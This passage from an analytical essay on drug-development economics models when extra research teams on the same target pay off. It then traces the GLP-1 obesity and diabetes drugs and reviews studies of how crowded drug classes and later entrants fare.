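Five failures lower v only slightly for a strong target, since most teams fail even when the target is right. For a target that began at v = 0.3, the same five failures cut v by more than half.

Even so, after five failures a sixth team on the moderate target has a 0.025 chance of success, which is better than the 0.02 chance at the long shot. Before the results came in, a sixth team would have added only 0.0197 to the chance of success, because there was a one-in-five chance that one of the first five would succeed and make the sixth unnecessary. A funder who paid for one team at a time and saw each result before paying for the next would give up on the moderate target after seven failures and on the strong one after twenty.

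A failure should count more against a target when the attempt was a good one. If q were 0.5, five failures would lower v to 0.22 if it started at 0.9, and to 0.01 if it started at 0.3. A trial in which the drug clearly blocked its target and the patients got no better is even stronger evidence against the target. Sixteen companies' cancer drugs failed on the receptor IGF-1R. If v had started at 0.3 and q had been 0.2, a sixteenth company that could see fifteen unexplained failures would have put its own chance of success at about 0.003.

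### Testing the target first

If failures are informative, a funder may do better to test the target before paying for many teams. For the moderate target, with one team's budget as the unit of cost, ten teams at once cost 10 and have a 0.268 chance of producing a drug. If a test costing 2 can settle whether the target is right, the funder can run it first and pay for the ten teams only if the result is positive. That happens 30% of the time, so the average cost is 2 + 0.3 × 10 = 5, half as much for the same chance of a drug.

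A test like this saves money whenever it costs less than (1 − v) × n, the average amount that would be spent on teams working on a wrong target. That limit is 7 for the moderate target but only 1 for the strong target, where a test costing 2 would raise the average total cost from 10 to 11. Staging is most useful for targets that are promising enough to attract many teams but still likely to be wrong.

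Real tests can give wrong results, as the rat test of compactin did. Suppose the test rejects a right target 20% of the time and passes a wrong one 10% of the time. The average cost is then 5.1 team budgets, but the chance of a drug drops from 0.268 to 0.214. Staging still makes sense if a successful drug is worth less than about 90 team budgets. Above that, the value lost in missed drugs exceeds the money the test saves.

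Testing also takes time, so patients wait longer for the drug if the target turns out to be right. The value lost through that wait is L, again in team budgets. A perfect test saves 5 team budgets on average, but the delay loses L in the 26.8% of cases where a drug eventually arrives, so the test is worthwhile only if L is below about 19. A funder can also compromise by starting three teams alongside the test and adding seven more if the result is positive.

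| Plan | Average cost | Chance of a drug without delay | Chance of a drug after a delay | Best when L is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test, then ten teams | 5 | 0 | 0.268 | Below about 14 |
| Test and three teams, then seven more | 7.1 | 0.146 | 0.121 | Between about 14 and 24 |
| Ten teams at once | 10 | 0.268 | 0 | Above about 24 |

L is very large in a pandemic. *Expanding capacity for vaccines against Covid-19 and future pandemics* (Athey, Castillo and colleagues, 2022) puts the economic and human losses from Covid-19 in the trillions of dollars, and argues that drug companies on their own are unlikely to invest in vaccine capacity on the scale or at the speed that society needs. L is much smaller for most diseases, but a company may still refuse to wait, because even a delay that does patients little harm can put it behind its competitors.

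### When attempts are near copies

The formula treats ten teams as ten separate chances, but teams that use nearly the same molecule tend to succeed or fail together. Suppose the ten teams on the strong target use only two designs, with five teams on each, and all the teams on a design succeed or fail together. Their combined chance of success is then 0.9 × (1 − 0.8²), or 0.32, instead of 0.80. An eleventh team with one of the existing designs would add nothing, while a team with a third design would add 0.115. Even if the third design were only half as likely to work, it would add 0.058.

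*Probabilistic Modeling of Venture Capital Portfolio Outliers* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about investments in start-ups whose success depends partly on shared factors such as sector and location. An investor can do better by backing a group with lower odds of success if its results are only weakly correlated with those of the other investments. When results are correlated, even a large improvement in each start-up's own odds reduces the risk of a very bad outcome only gradually.

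Competition tends to make the copying worse. In Dasgupta and Maskin's model, two firms choose how similar to make their projects, and more unusual projects cost more. A firm that makes its project less like its rival's raises the chance that one succeeds when the other fails. Society gains from that, but the firm ignores the part of the gain that goes to its rival, so the two projects end up too similar. Dasgupta and Maskin leave open whether competition produces too much research overall.

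Copies also make failures weaker evidence against the target. Ten failures from ten different designs would lower v from 0.9 to 0.49, but ten failures from two designs count as only two and would lower it to 0.85.

### When the best drug matters more than the first

Atorvastatin shows that another assumption, that a second success is worthless, can be badly wrong. Suppose instead that the value of a working drug is equally likely to fall anywhere between zero and twice the average, and that patients end up taking the best one. A later success then adds value whenever it is better than all the earlier ones.

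The tenth team on the strong target then adds 0.055, more than double the 0.024 it added before. The strong target now deserves 20 teams before the long shot gets its first, and the moderate target deserves nine. These increases are large because drug quality varies so much in the example. If every successful drug were equally good, the strong target would again deserve ten teams and the moderate target five. The situation is close to this when doctors can already choose among several similar drugs, unless different patients do well on different drugs.

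### When others learn from the attempt

A project can also help later ones, including projects at other companies. Frankel, Krieger and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation and Learning in R&D Investment*, measured this by comparing the chemical structures of drugs in a commercial database. They scored a drug as novel if its molecule was unlike any that had already entered clinical trials. A drug's successors were later molecules that closely resembled it but did not resemble any drug that came before it.

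One example is telapristone, a drug for fibroids in the womb. Its maker halted development when patients suffered liver damage, but five similar molecules followed. One of them, ulipristal, came from a different company, was approved in 2010 and is now on the World Health Organization's list of essential medicines.

Among roughly 3,800 drugs that entered trials in the United States, those one standard deviation more novel had 29% more successors than average. Their successors also earned 32% more, although this difference was not statistically significant at the usual threshold. The novel drugs themselves were more likely to fail, but failed drugs can still lead to valuable successors. The successors of unapproved drugs earned more than $16 billion a year in total, compared with about $10 billion for the successors of approved drugs. The total was higher for unapproved drugs because so many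 more drugs fail, but on average an approved drug's successors earned almost five times as much as an unapproved drug's. The unapproved group also included some drugs still in development.

Structural similarity is only indirect evidence that one group of chemists learned from another. The definition also favours novel drugs, because when a molecule closely resembles an earlier one, drugs that followed the later molecule may be credited to the earlier one. This bias is less of a worry because Frankel and colleagues found the same pattern when they defined novelty by whether the drug had a new target. Their measure also omits what companies learn when another company's failure persuades them to abandon a bad idea.

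About half of the successors' revenue went to rival companies, so much of the benefit of exploring new ground goes to competitors. The companies in the study were less likely to take novel drugs into trials, and the novel drugs that won approval earned more, as we would expect if companies held them to a higher standard. This reluctance appeared stronger in areas with more competitors, but the difference was estimated too imprecisely to rule out chance.

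A planner would count what everyone learns from the long shot's first team. If those lessons are worth half as much as the team's direct contribution, the team's total value rises from 0.02 to 0.03. The strong target then deserves nine teams before the long shot gets one, and the moderate target deserves four. If the lessons are worth as much as the direct contribution, the numbers fall to seven and two. Lessons from a first attempt therefore matter most when the crowded alternative is also unproven.

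## How later entrants improve a class: the GLP-1 drugs

Atorvastatin improved on a class of drugs that already worked well. The first GLP-1 drug left far more room for improvement. Patients had to inject it twice a day, it often caused nausea, and it barely changed their weight.

GLP-1 is a hormone the gut releases when a person eats. It makes the pancreas release more insulin, but only when blood sugar is high, so it rarely drives blood sugar too low. It also slows stomach emptying and acts on the brain to reduce hunger. A drug that activates the GLP-1 receptor can therefore treat type 2 diabetes, obesity or both.

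Researchers tested the target in people before anyone had a usable drug, by giving them the hormone itself. According to the timeline in *GLP-1 based therapy of obesity and type 2 diabetes*, researchers showed in 1993 that an infusion of GLP-1 brings blood sugar back to normal in people with type 2 diabetes, in 1998 that GLP-1 reduces appetite in humans, and in 2002 that six weeks of infusion under the skin lowers both blood sugar and weight. So v was already high for diabetes. The difficulty was q, making a molecule that works, because an enzyme called DPP-4 breaks GLP-1 down so quickly that its half-life in the blood is about two minutes.

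### From two injections a day to one a week

Exenatide, which reached the market for diabetes in 2005, is a synthetic version of a peptide (a short protein) from the venom of the Gila monster, a lizard. The enzyme DPP-4 does not easily cut this peptide, but exenatide's half-life is still only about 2.4 hours, according to Drucker's *GLP-1-based therapies for diabetes, obesity and beyond*, so patients inject it twice daily. They lose 1–2% of their weight. Early GLP-1 drugs also caused nausea and vomiting when the dose was raised too fast, because the level in the blood rose sharply within hours of an injection.

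Liraglutide, from the Danish company Novo Nordisk, is much closer to the human hormone. The company's chemists attached a chain of 16 carbon atoms that binds to albumin, a common blood protein, which shields the drug from the enzyme and slows its removal by the kidneys. The half-life rose to 13–15 hours, long enough for one injection a day. Regulators approved liraglutide for diabetes in 2010 and, at a higher dose, for obesity in 2014. In a 26-week trial against a weekly form of exenatide, liraglutide lowered blood sugar and weight more but caused more stomach trouble.

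A later drug can improve a class without being stronger. Dulaglutide, approved in 2014, needs one injection a week because it joins two modified GLP-1 molecules to part of an antibody. In a 26-week trial, it matched daily liraglutide on blood sugar, but patients lost slightly less weight. It was still an improvement for anyone who disliked daily injections.

Semaglutide, also from Novo Nordisk, combined weekly dosing with a stronger effect. It has a longer carbon chain than liraglutide and resists DPP-4 better. Regulators approved it for diabetes in 2017 (as Ozempic) and for obesity in 2021 (as Wegovy). Over 40 weeks, it lowered blood sugar and weight more than dulaglutide did. Close Concerns' *Obesity Competitive Landscape* (2026) reports that patients in an obesity trial lost about 16% of their weight on semaglutide, significantly more than on liraglutide. Novo Nordisk was competing with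 its own earlier drug, so this improvement came from a later molecule but not from a new entrant.

### Tirzepatide and retatrutide

The American company Eli Lilly instead added a second target. Tirzepatide activates the receptors for both GLP-1 and GIP, another gut hormone that stimulates insulin. GIP by itself had done less than GLP-1 for blood sugar and weight, and Drucker notes that companies had already tested, in people with diabetes, two other drugs that act on both receptors. Neither was clearly better than a plain GLP-1 drug. A company that abandoned the combination because of those results would have missed what became the best-selling approach in the class.

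The most useful evidence on tirzepatide comes from SURMOUNT-5, a trial that compared it directly with semaglutide. The American College of Cardiology's *SURMOUNT-5* (2025) reports that researchers randomly assigned 751 adults with obesity but without diabetes to one of the two drugs, at the highest dose they could tolerate. After 72 weeks, patients had lost an average of 20.2% of their weight on tirzepatide and 13.7% on semaglutide. About 32% of the tirzepatide group lost at least a quarter of their weight, twice the share in the semaglutide group. Side effects were no more common overall on tirzepatide, since *A Short-Term Cost-Effectiveness Analysis of Tirzepatide Versus Semaglutide* reports that 76.7% of patients on tirzepatide and 79.0% on semaglutide had at least one adverse event.

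The result calls for some caution because the trial was Lilly's own and, as Eli Lilly's *Zepbound (tirzepatide) showed superior weight loss over Wegovy (semaglutide)* (2025) states, open-label, so patients knew which drug they were taking. Knowing this could affect how hard they tried to lose weight and who dropped out, but it is unlikely to account for a gap of 6.5 percentage points. The gap looks smaller in ordinary practice. *Comparative effectiveness of tirzepatide and semaglutide for obesity management* followed 2,396 American patients who kept taking their drug for six months and found a difference of 2.3 points. But six months is early, and fewer of the tirzepatide patients had reached the higher doses.

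Some of tirzepatide's lead may also be due to dose, as some of atorvastatin's was. Novo Nordisk has since tripled the top dose of injected Wegovy, from 2.4 to 7.2 mg, and the FDA approved the new dose in March 2026. In the supporting trial, weight loss beyond placebo was 18.3% on the new dose and 15.1% on the old one. That 3.2-point gain is about half the gap in SURMOUNT-5. Close Concerns points out that nobody has compared the 7.2 mg dose directly with tirzepatide.

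Retatrutide, Lilly's next drug, also activates a third receptor, for the hormone glucagon. Its main obesity trial, TRIUMPH-1, randomised 2,339 people with an average body mass index (BMI) of 40 (Kohli, 2026, *Retatrutide Shows Remarkable Weight Loss in Phase 3 TRIUMPH-1 Trial*). After 80 weeks, people on the highest dose had lost 28.3% of their weight, compared with 2.2% on placebo. The lowest dose produced a loss of 19.0%, and fewer people stopped taking it because of side effects than stopped taking the placebo, according to Lilly's announcement (Biopharma Boardroom, *Eli Lilly and Company Reports Phase 3 TRIUMPH-1 Trial*). Analysts quoted by Clinical Trials Arena expect side effects to confine retatrutide to heavier patients and tirzepatide to remain the usual choice. Lilly plans to apply for US approval in early 2027.

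In October 2026 Lilly reported that retatrutide had also outperformed semaglutide in a direct comparison (chemXplore, *Lilly's retatrutide shows large weight and A1C reductions*). The semaglutide group received 2 mg a week, the top dose for diabetes, which is lower than either of the top doses for obesity. The trial also does not show how much retatrutide improves on tirzepatide, which a patient choosing between Lilly's two drugs would want to know.

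| Newer drug | Older drug | Patients | Weeks | Weight lost on newer drug | Weight lost on older drug |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dulaglutide 1.5 mg | Liraglutide 1.8 mg | Type 2 diabetes | 26 | 2.9 kg | 3.6 kg |
| Tirzepatide 15 mg | Semaglutide 1 mg | Type 2 diabetes | 40 | 11.2 kg | 5.7 kg |
| Tirzepatide, highest tolerated dose | Semaglutide, highest tolerated dose | Obesity, no diabetes | 72 | 20.2% | 13.7% |
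| Retatrutide | Semaglutide 2 mg | Type 2 diabetes | 80 | About 20% | 9.4% |

### Why results from separate trials mislead

Press coverage often ranks these drugs by the results of their best-known trials. Henderson (2026), in *GLP-1 agonist clinical pipeline 2026*, describes a "staircase of efficacy" in which weight loss rises from about 15% with semaglutide to 21% with tirzepatide and 28% with retatrutide. The order is probably right, but the sizes of the gaps are unreliable because the trials differed in length, in who took part and in how people who stopped treatment were counted.

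Results for a single drug vary almost as much as the steps from one drug to the next. *GIP in Cardiovascular and Kidney Disease* reports that, at the same dose and over the same 72 weeks, tirzepatide produced 17.8% weight loss beyond placebo in people without diabetes but only 11.6% in people with it. In another trial, people who took tirzepatide for 36 weeks and then stayed on it for another year lost 25.3% in total, five percentage points more than people taking it in SURMOUNT-5.

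Comparing drugs across separate trials can reverse their ranking. Reuters reported in December 2025 that people with diabetes lost nearly 8% of their weight on orforglipron, a Lilly pill, and said this compared favourably with the roughly 6% that patients had lost on the highest dose of Ozempic. In the October 2026 trial against retatrutide, people on that dose of Ozempic lost 9.4%. Judged by the percentages alone, orforglipron ranks above Ozempic in the first comparison and below it in the second. The newer trial lasted twice as long as the orforglipron trial, which may explain the difference.

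Comparing trials in similar patients helps somewhat. In people without diabetes, the highest dose of retatrutide produced about 26 percentage points more weight loss than placebo, and tirzepatide produced about 18 points more. In people with diabetes, HCPLive's *Retatrutide Meets Phase 3 Weight-Loss Endpoints in 2 Obesity Trials* (2026) reports losses of 20.8% on retatrutide and 4.0% on placebo, a difference of about 17 points, compared with about 12 for tirzepatide. Retatrutide had the larger advantage over placebo in both groups, so it is very likely the stronger drug, but only a direct trial can settle how much stronger.

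Outcomes other than weight also matter. Semaglutide has US approval for reducing heart attacks and strokes in people with obesity and heart disease, based on a large trial. Tirzepatide causes more weight loss but had no such approval as of September 2026. Its greater effect on weight may well prevent more heart attacks, just as stronger statins did, but a trial is needed to confirm this, because torcetrapib improved cholesterol levels and still increased deaths.

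### Pills

Nearly all GLP-1 drugs have been injections because the stomach digests peptides. Novo Nordisk made a semaglutide tablet by combining the drug with a substance that helps it through the stomach wall. Only about 1% of the drug reaches the blood, so a week of daily 25 mg tablets contains more than 70 times as much semaglutide as the standard weekly 2.4 mg injection. Patients also have to take the tablet on an empty stomach. The FDA approved this Wegovy pill for obesity in December 2025. Close Concerns puts weight loss at up to 14%, similar to the standard injection.

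Orforglipron, which the FDA approved in April 2026 under the brand name Foundayo, is a small synthetic molecule rather than a peptide. Chemists at the Japanese company Chugai discovered it, and Lilly licensed it in 2018. It is a pill that people can take with or without food. Weight loss in its main obesity trial was about 11%, roughly half of what patients lose on tirzepatide. But Drucker explains that pills like this need neither injection pens nor refrigerated transport, and that small molecules are easier to make in very large quantities. Orforglipron is therefore the better drug for people who refuse injections or live where no pharmacy can supply them.

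### Drugs that failed against a good target

In June 2023 Pfizer dropped lotiglipron, a once-daily GLP-1 pill, after finding raised liver enzymes in trial participants, and turned to danuglipron, which patients took twice a day. That December it dropped the twice-daily version too, because more than half of the patients in a mid-stage trial had stopped taking it (Fierce Biotech, *Pfizer cans twice-daily oral obesity program after half of patients leave trial*). The most common side effects were nausea and vomiting. Pfizer then worked on a once-daily version of danuglipron, but ended that work in April 2025 after one participant developed a liver injury that the drug may have caused.

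A single liver injury among about 1,400 study participants could justify abandoning danuglipron, because tens of millions of people might take an obesity pill. If the true rate were one in 1,400, there would be about 700 liver injuries per million users. Participants' liver enzymes rose about as often as with approved drugs in the class, according to Fidelity's *Pfizer ends development of weight-loss pill danuglipron*, and one case can't establish that rate of injury. But ruling it out would have taken a much larger trial, for a drug that was behind its competitors and hard to tolerate.

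Several drugs that act on the GLP-1 receptor were already helping patients, so these failures cast no doubt on the receptor as a target. But they raised the possibility that small molecules acting on it tend to harm the liver, which would have been a risk for every company developing such a pill. Orforglipron's approval makes that much less likely. Orforglipron also binds to the receptor differently from danuglipron, which was one reason to treat it as a separate attempt rather than a copy.

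Other failures had more to do with the competition. Pfizer dropped a third GLP-1 pill in 2025, and told Fierce Biotech that it did so after reviewing early data and "the GLP-1 landscape", not because of safety. GlaxoSmithKline's weekly injection, albiglutide, reached the market in 2014, but the company announced its withdrawal in 2017. *Phage Display as a Promising Platform for Peptide Drug Discovery* attributes the withdrawal to low demand after patients and doctors chose rivals such as liraglutide. Albiglutide counts as a success in the marginal-team formula because the target was right and the drug worked, but it added little because better drugs were available.

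### The programme Pfizer abandoned

A field can also have too few teams, as GLP-1 did at the start. In the late 1980s a start-up whose members included Jeffrey Flier of Harvard developed a GLP-1 compound for diabetes. Pfizer paid for trials in people, which confirmed that the compound lowered blood sugar and slowed stomach emptying. In 1991 Pfizer ended the project, and the start-up closed.

In *Ozempic Sat Unused for Decades*, Bylund quotes Flier's account that senior Pfizer managers expected insulin to remain the only diabetes treatment that patients inject. Flier writes that nobody explained how they had reached this view, which proved wrong fourteen years later, when exenatide went on sale. By his account, Pfizer left because of a guess about what patients would accept, not because the target looked bad. Flier had a stake in the start-up and is describing a decision made by others, but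 what he says about the target is consistent with the trial results.

Pfizer's exit in 1991 may have delayed treatment for patients by several years, but hardly by the thirty that Bylund's title suggests. Researchers did not identify DPP-4 as the enzyme that breaks down GLP-1 until 1995, or show that GLP-1 reduces appetite in humans until 1998. If Pfizer had stayed, it would still have had to overcome GLP-1's two-minute half-life, and would have thought it was making a diabetes drug. By Bylund's account, Novo Nordisk took over the licence in 1992, so work on the target continued.

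Even a delay of a few years is a large loss for a disease this common, and extra teams make such a delay less likely, a benefit that the formula in the last section leaves out. If each company has an even chance of dropping a sound programme for a bad reason, and three companies decide independently, the chance that all three drop it is one in eight. Extra teams give less protection when companies share a prejudice. ConscienHealth (2025), a blog on obesity, recounts that Lilly initially walked away from a patent on GLP-1 for treating obesity, and blames a widespread belief that obesity is harmless. If most drug companies believed that, a second or third sponsor might have made the same mistake.

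Pfizer has since spent heavily to return to the field. It bought the biotech company Metsera for its obesity drugs, and in December 2025 it agreed to pay YaoPharma, a Chinese company, $150 million upfront and up to $1.94 billion later for another GLP-1 pill.

### Supply and prices

For several years, patients' main problem was getting the drugs. Shortages of Wegovy in the United States began in 2021 and ended in February 2025. During a shortage, a second drug helps a great deal even if it is no better than the first, because it reaches patients who would otherwise go without. The FDA approved Lilly's tirzepatide for obesity in 2023. It is unclear how much of the recovery came from Novo Nordisk expanding its supply of Wegovy and how much from patients taking tirzepatide instead.

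Competing drugs also give buyers bargaining power. A buyer can threaten to leave a drug off its list only if patients have an alternative, so a company with a close rival has a reason to offer discounts. Close Concerns reports that CVS Caremark, which manages drug benefits for American employers and insurers, made Wegovy the only GLP-1 drug for obesity on its standard list from July 2025. Patients do not always gain directly from this bargaining. Two months before the change took effect, SURMOUNT-5 had reported that patients lost less weight on Wegovy than on its rival tirzepatide.

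Other factors were also lowering prices at the time, and none depended on having many companies in the class. Close Concerns lists two US government policies, Most Favored Nation, which ties American prices to those in other wealthy countries, and price negotiation by Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people. A government can put the same pressure on a single manufacturer. In some countries semaglutide's patents have expired and generic copies are on sale, and American pharmacies have continued to mix their own versions, a practice known as compounding. A fall in the price of Wegovy in 2026 is therefore weak evidence of a benefit from having many companies in the class. Much better evidence would be discounts that private buyers win by making Lilly and Novo Nordisk compete for their business in a market still under patent.

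### What another entrant adds now

By Lloyd's count, nearly 300 drugs targeting the GLP-1 receptor were in development in January 2026. Yet every GLP-1 drug with US approval for obesity comes from Novo Nordisk or Lilly. Smaller companies contributed more than this suggests, since Lilly licensed orforglipron from Chugai, but most companies developing GLP-1 drugs have not yet brought one to American patients.

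In the earlier model, drugs vary in quality and patients end up taking the best one. As a rough guide, it implies that the second successful drug adds a third as much as the first, the fifth a fifteenth, and the eleventh a sixty-sixth. Even the eleventh may be worth having because obesity is so common. Reuters cites forecasts of about $150 billion in annual sales within a decade, and a small improvement for so many patients could outweigh a first treatment for a rare disease.

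The GLP-1 drugs have improved faster than this model of random draws predicts, because their makers built on earlier drugs. Novo Nordisk developed semaglutide using what it had learned from liraglutide, and Lilly built retatrutide on tirzepatide. That history supports funding successive generations of drugs much more than it supports having twenty companies work on the same generation at once.

Close Concerns listed 11 obesity candidates in phase 3 in September 2026, not counting retatrutide. Five have close predecessors on the market. Two of these are pills that act on the GLP-1 receptor alone, like orforglipron, and three act on the GLP-1 and GIP receptors, like tirzepatide. The five could still prove more effective or easier to tolerate, and a pill that works like tirzepatide would be useful, but they are most likely to help by lowering prices and increasing supply.

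The others take more distinct approaches. Two imitate amylin, a hormone from the pancreas that also reduces appetite, and may suit people who cannot tolerate GLP-1 drugs. Novo Nordisk's CagriSema combines an amylin drug with semaglutide. It produced 22.7% weight loss in one trial, short of the 25% the company had hoped for. The FDA is due to decide on it by the end of 2026. Amgen's MariTide needs only one injection a month and blocks the GIP receptor, which tirzepatide activates. It is puzzling that both activating and blocking the receptor reduce weight, and this suggests researchers can still learn from unusual designs. In a small early trial of MariTide, some people were still more than 10% below their starting weight five months after their last dose. Lasting weight loss could matter more than a few extra percentage points, because people in one semaglutide trial who had lost 17.3% of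 their weight regained about two-thirds of that loss within a year of stopping.

Investment in these newer designs has grown much faster than the evidence about them. The consultancy Deloitte estimates that drugs acting on GLP-1 or GIP made up about 25% of the forecast sales of large companies' late-stage pipelines in 2025, up from 1% in 2022 (The Pharmaceutical Journal, *Obesity drugs replace oncology as highest value area for drug development*, 2026). Excluding these drugs, the expected return on those pipelines was 2.9%, down from 3.8% a year earlier. Deloitte also found that analysts favour new GLP-1 combinations over drugs with entirely new mechanisms.

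These figures explain why companies keep entering, but they don't show whether patients need more entrants. Forecast sales include sales that a new drug would take from Wegovy or Zepbound, Lilly's brand of tirzepatide for obesity. Removing the most promising drugs makes any pipeline look worse, so the 2.9% alone is weak evidence of neglect. The fall from 3.8% is more worrying, because both figures exclude the obesity drugs. Society loses little when money moves into obesity if the alternatives really have become less promising, but if they only look less profitable beside a very large market, patients with other diseases are losing research that might have helped them.

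Some companies have decided that the field is full. In November 2025, the Danish company Zealand paused a drug that acts on GLP-1 and a related hormone. Its chief medical officer cited the increasingly crowded market. Zealand kept its amylin drug, which it is developing with Roche.

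## How crowded classes do on average

The statins and the GLP-1 drugs make crowding look worthwhile, but people remember them because they succeeded, so they are poor evidence about crowded classes in general. Critics of crowding also choose their example by its outcome when they start from IGF-1R, where all sixteen companies failed. A fair estimate has to start from a list of projects chosen without regard to how they turned out.

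### Twenty years of drug projects

Researchers at the drug company Vertex built such a list from Cortellis, a commercial database of drugs in development, using records from 1996 to April 2016. They counted one project for each disease in which a company pursued a given drug, for a total of 22,587 projects across about 10,000 drugs. They then grouped projects that used the same mechanism for the same indication, such as blocking HMG-CoA reductase to treat high cholesterol, into 15,101 mechanism-indication pairs. They counted a project as a success if it at least reached an application for approval.

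| Pairs of mechanism and indication | Pairs | Successful projects | Discontinued projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one success | 2,414 | 3,927 | 2,335 |
| Five or more successes (included above) | 128 | 880 | Not reported |
| At least one failure and no success | 8,066 | 0 | 11,153 |
| Five or more failures and no success (included above) | 193 | 0 | 1,580 |
| No result yet | 4,621 | 0 | 0 |

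Even on pairs that produced a success, companies discontinued 37% of the completed projects. That figure understates the risk to a later entrant, because each pair was included only if it had a success. Excluding one success per pair leaves 3,848 projects, of which 1,513 (39%) succeeded. Some of the failures came before the pair's first success, so projects that finished after it must have succeeded at least 39% of the time, compared with 23% for completed projects across the whole database. A later team's odds were therefore much better once somebody had succeeded, as they should be when v rises to 100%.

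Some targets were right but extremely hard to make drugs for. Of 49 completed projects against the hepatitis C polymerase, an enzyme the virus needs to copy itself, only two succeeded. Many candidates were toxic, or the virus became resistant to them. But one of the two successes was sofosbuvir, which helped raise cure rates and made treatment shorter and safer. If q was really 2 in 49, ten teams would have had only about a one-in-three chance of producing any drug, so a large crowd was easy to justify.

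Drugs that block renin, an enzyme involved in raising blood pressure, did about as badly, with one success in 24. The main problem was that the body absorbed and handled them poorly. Doctors already had several other kinds of blood pressure drug, including two from much more successful classes. Work on renin therefore had less to offer patients than work on hepatitis C, although the success rates were almost the same.

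The 193 target-disease pairs with at least five failures and no success accounted for 14% of discontinued projects on pairs that never succeeded. For example, companies tried 28 drugs that block an enzyme called ACAT for hardened arteries, and 14 that block p38, a signalling protein, for rheumatoid arthritis. The Vertex researchers conclude that the industry has tended to overcommit to certain pairs despite mounting evidence against them.

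Five failures are weak evidence for that conclusion. If a target is right and each project has a one-in-five chance of success, five projects in a row will fail about a third of the time. Sponsors running projects side by side also could not learn from each other's results. Twenty-eight failures are much stronger evidence, since at the same odds that many projects in a row would fail only about one time in 500. The last few ACAT projects are hard to defend if their sponsors knew about the earlier ones.

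Most of the failures also occurred outside crowds. Among the pairs that never succeeded, 6,671 had only one discontinued project each, and these made up 60% of the failures. Their share of the money spent may have been much smaller, because stopping a project before trials in people is cheap and the researchers could not tell how many of the lone projects ended that early.

Grouping projects by pair can understate crowding. The database splits Alzheimer's drugs that act on amyloid into four mechanisms, with 26, 25, 24 and 18 discontinued projects. All of these projects depended on the amyloid hypothesis, so they shared much of their risk. Together they make a crowd of about 93 projects, or fewer if some drugs appear under more than one mechanism. None had succeeded by April 2016. The FDA has since approved antibodies that clear amyloid, so a pair's place in the table can change.

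Splitting by indication has a similar effect. Among ongoing projects for diseases that already had a successful mechanism, only 12% used such a mechanism, which the researchers take as a sign that companies were being innovative. But their method treats PD-1 drugs for breast cancer as a new pairing of mechanism and disease, even though PD-1 drugs had already succeeded in melanoma, so a company could work on one of the most crowded targets in medicine and still count as exploring.

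The counts do not show what share of crowds succeed. The table defines its two crowded groups by their results, and hepatitis C polymerase, with two successes and 47 failures, belongs to neither. Infections make up 31% of the 128 most successful pairs, partly because the database lists an antibiotic separately for each bacterium it treats. The totals also mix drugs that failed with drugs whose makers gave up because a rival was ahead, and they give sofosbuvir the same weight as a drug that barely improved on its predecessor.

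### Most later drugs were already in trials

One explanation for crowding is that companies wait for a rival's approval and then copy the drug. The Tufts Center for the Study of Drug Development has tested this by checking how far along in development later drugs were when the FDA approved the first in their class. The table combines DiMasi and Paquette's figures for classes that opened in or before 1998 with the centre's later results, which Mezher (2015) reported in *Competition Quickly Follows First-In-Class Approvals*.

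| When the FDA approved the first drug | Later drugs that had already reached human trials | Later drugs that had already reached phase 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1960s | 17% | 3% |
| 1970s | 27% | 13% |
| 1980–1984 | 50% | 11% |
| 1985–1989 | 67% | 39% |
| 1990–1994 | 92% | 45% |
| 1995–1998 | 96% | 67% |
| 1998–2011 | 66% | 42% |
| 2005–2011 | 90% | 57% |

The 90% for 2005–2011 is probably too high. These figures include a later drug only if it was approved by 2014, when the centre's count of marketed drugs ended. If the first drug in a class won approval in 2010, an imitator that began human trials afterwards would have had four years to reach the market, when ten is typical, so most such imitators would be missing. The 66% for 1998–2011 is more reliable because it includes older classes, whose slow followers had more time to appear. DiMasi and Paquette considered this problem in their own data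 and thought it minor. The classes of 1990–1994 support their view, since the share was still 92% after followers had had at least nine years to appear.

So a clear majority of later drugs, though perhaps not nine in ten, were in human trials before the first approval, which means that approval cannot be what drew their makers in. Work on the chemistry began even earlier. Applied Clinical Trials' *Nearly All Later Entrants to Drug Classes Were in Clinical Testing* (2015) reports that every later drug had a patent filed somewhere before the first approval. That seems to describe the recent classes, since *Competitive Development in Pharmacologic Classes* (DiMasi and Chakravarthy, 2016) reports the same for only "a substantial majority" of 79 later drugs in 43 classes. The first drug approved had also often started later than its rivals, so being "first-in-class" depends partly on whose trials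 went faster.

Racing is riskier than copying an approved drug because the racers commit while v is still uncertain. The Tufts figures include only the racers that won approval, so they don't measure how many others failed.

The finding that most followers were racing suits the drug industry, which helps to pay for the research. The private sector pays about 55% of Tufts CSDD's operating expenses, according to the centre's *Financial Disclosure*. *Competitiveness in follow-on drug R&D* reports that DiMasi has consulted for drug companies and been an expert witness in litigation involving them. Others can check the dates of patents, trials and approvals fairly easily, so the funding is a weak reason to doubt the timing, but it is more of a reason to be cautious about DiMasi and Paquette's further claim that the distinction between breakthrough and me-too drugs may mean little.

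### What later drugs add for patients

A company can race in good faith and still develop a drug that nobody needed. The FDA's priority rating, which speeds up the review of drugs that promise to improve on existing treatments, is a rough measure of value. DiMasi and Paquette found that about a third of follow-on drugs received it, compared with 80% of first-in-class drugs. Of the 75 follow-on drugs with the rating, 16 were at least the fourth follow-on in their class. Mezher reports that in the centre's later data, the share of follow-on drugs that received the rating rose to just over half.

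The rating is a forecast that the FDA makes before approval. DiMasi and Paquette's priority group includes older drugs from which the agency expected only a modest gain. Fast followers may also qualify more easily, since a drug that arrives soon after the first still enters a field with few good treatments.

Chambers, Thorat and colleagues (2016) compared first-in-class and later drugs using estimates of actual health gains, and presented the results at a health economics conference. They measured gains in quality-adjusted life-years (one equals a year in full health), relative to the standard treatment when each drug was approved. To be cautious, they left out estimates from industry-funded studies, which left 118 of the 392 new drugs that the FDA approved between 1999 and 2012.

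| | Drugs | Mean gain per patient | Median gain per patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-in-class | 47 | 0.49 years | 0.17 years, or about two months |
| Later in class | 71 | 0.09 years | 0.013 years, or about five days |

A typical later drug thus added very little. The mean gain from later drugs was seven times the median, so a few good ones account for most of the benefit, which fits the examples of atorvastatin and tirzepatide. The mean gain from a later drug was a little under a fifth of the gain from a first one. This is close to the result of the earlier model of varying drug quality, in which the third drug in a class adds a sixth as much as the first.

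This comparison overstates the first company's contribution. DiMasi and Chakravarthy found that the second drug in a class typically arrived 2.7 years after the first, so without the first company, patients would often have had a similar drug within about three years. That company's own contribution was earlier access. The rest of the 0.49 years should be credited to the target and to everyone who was close to developing a drug for it. The figures also omit any benefit from lower prices or better supply. In addition, 70% of the new drugs had no usable estimate.

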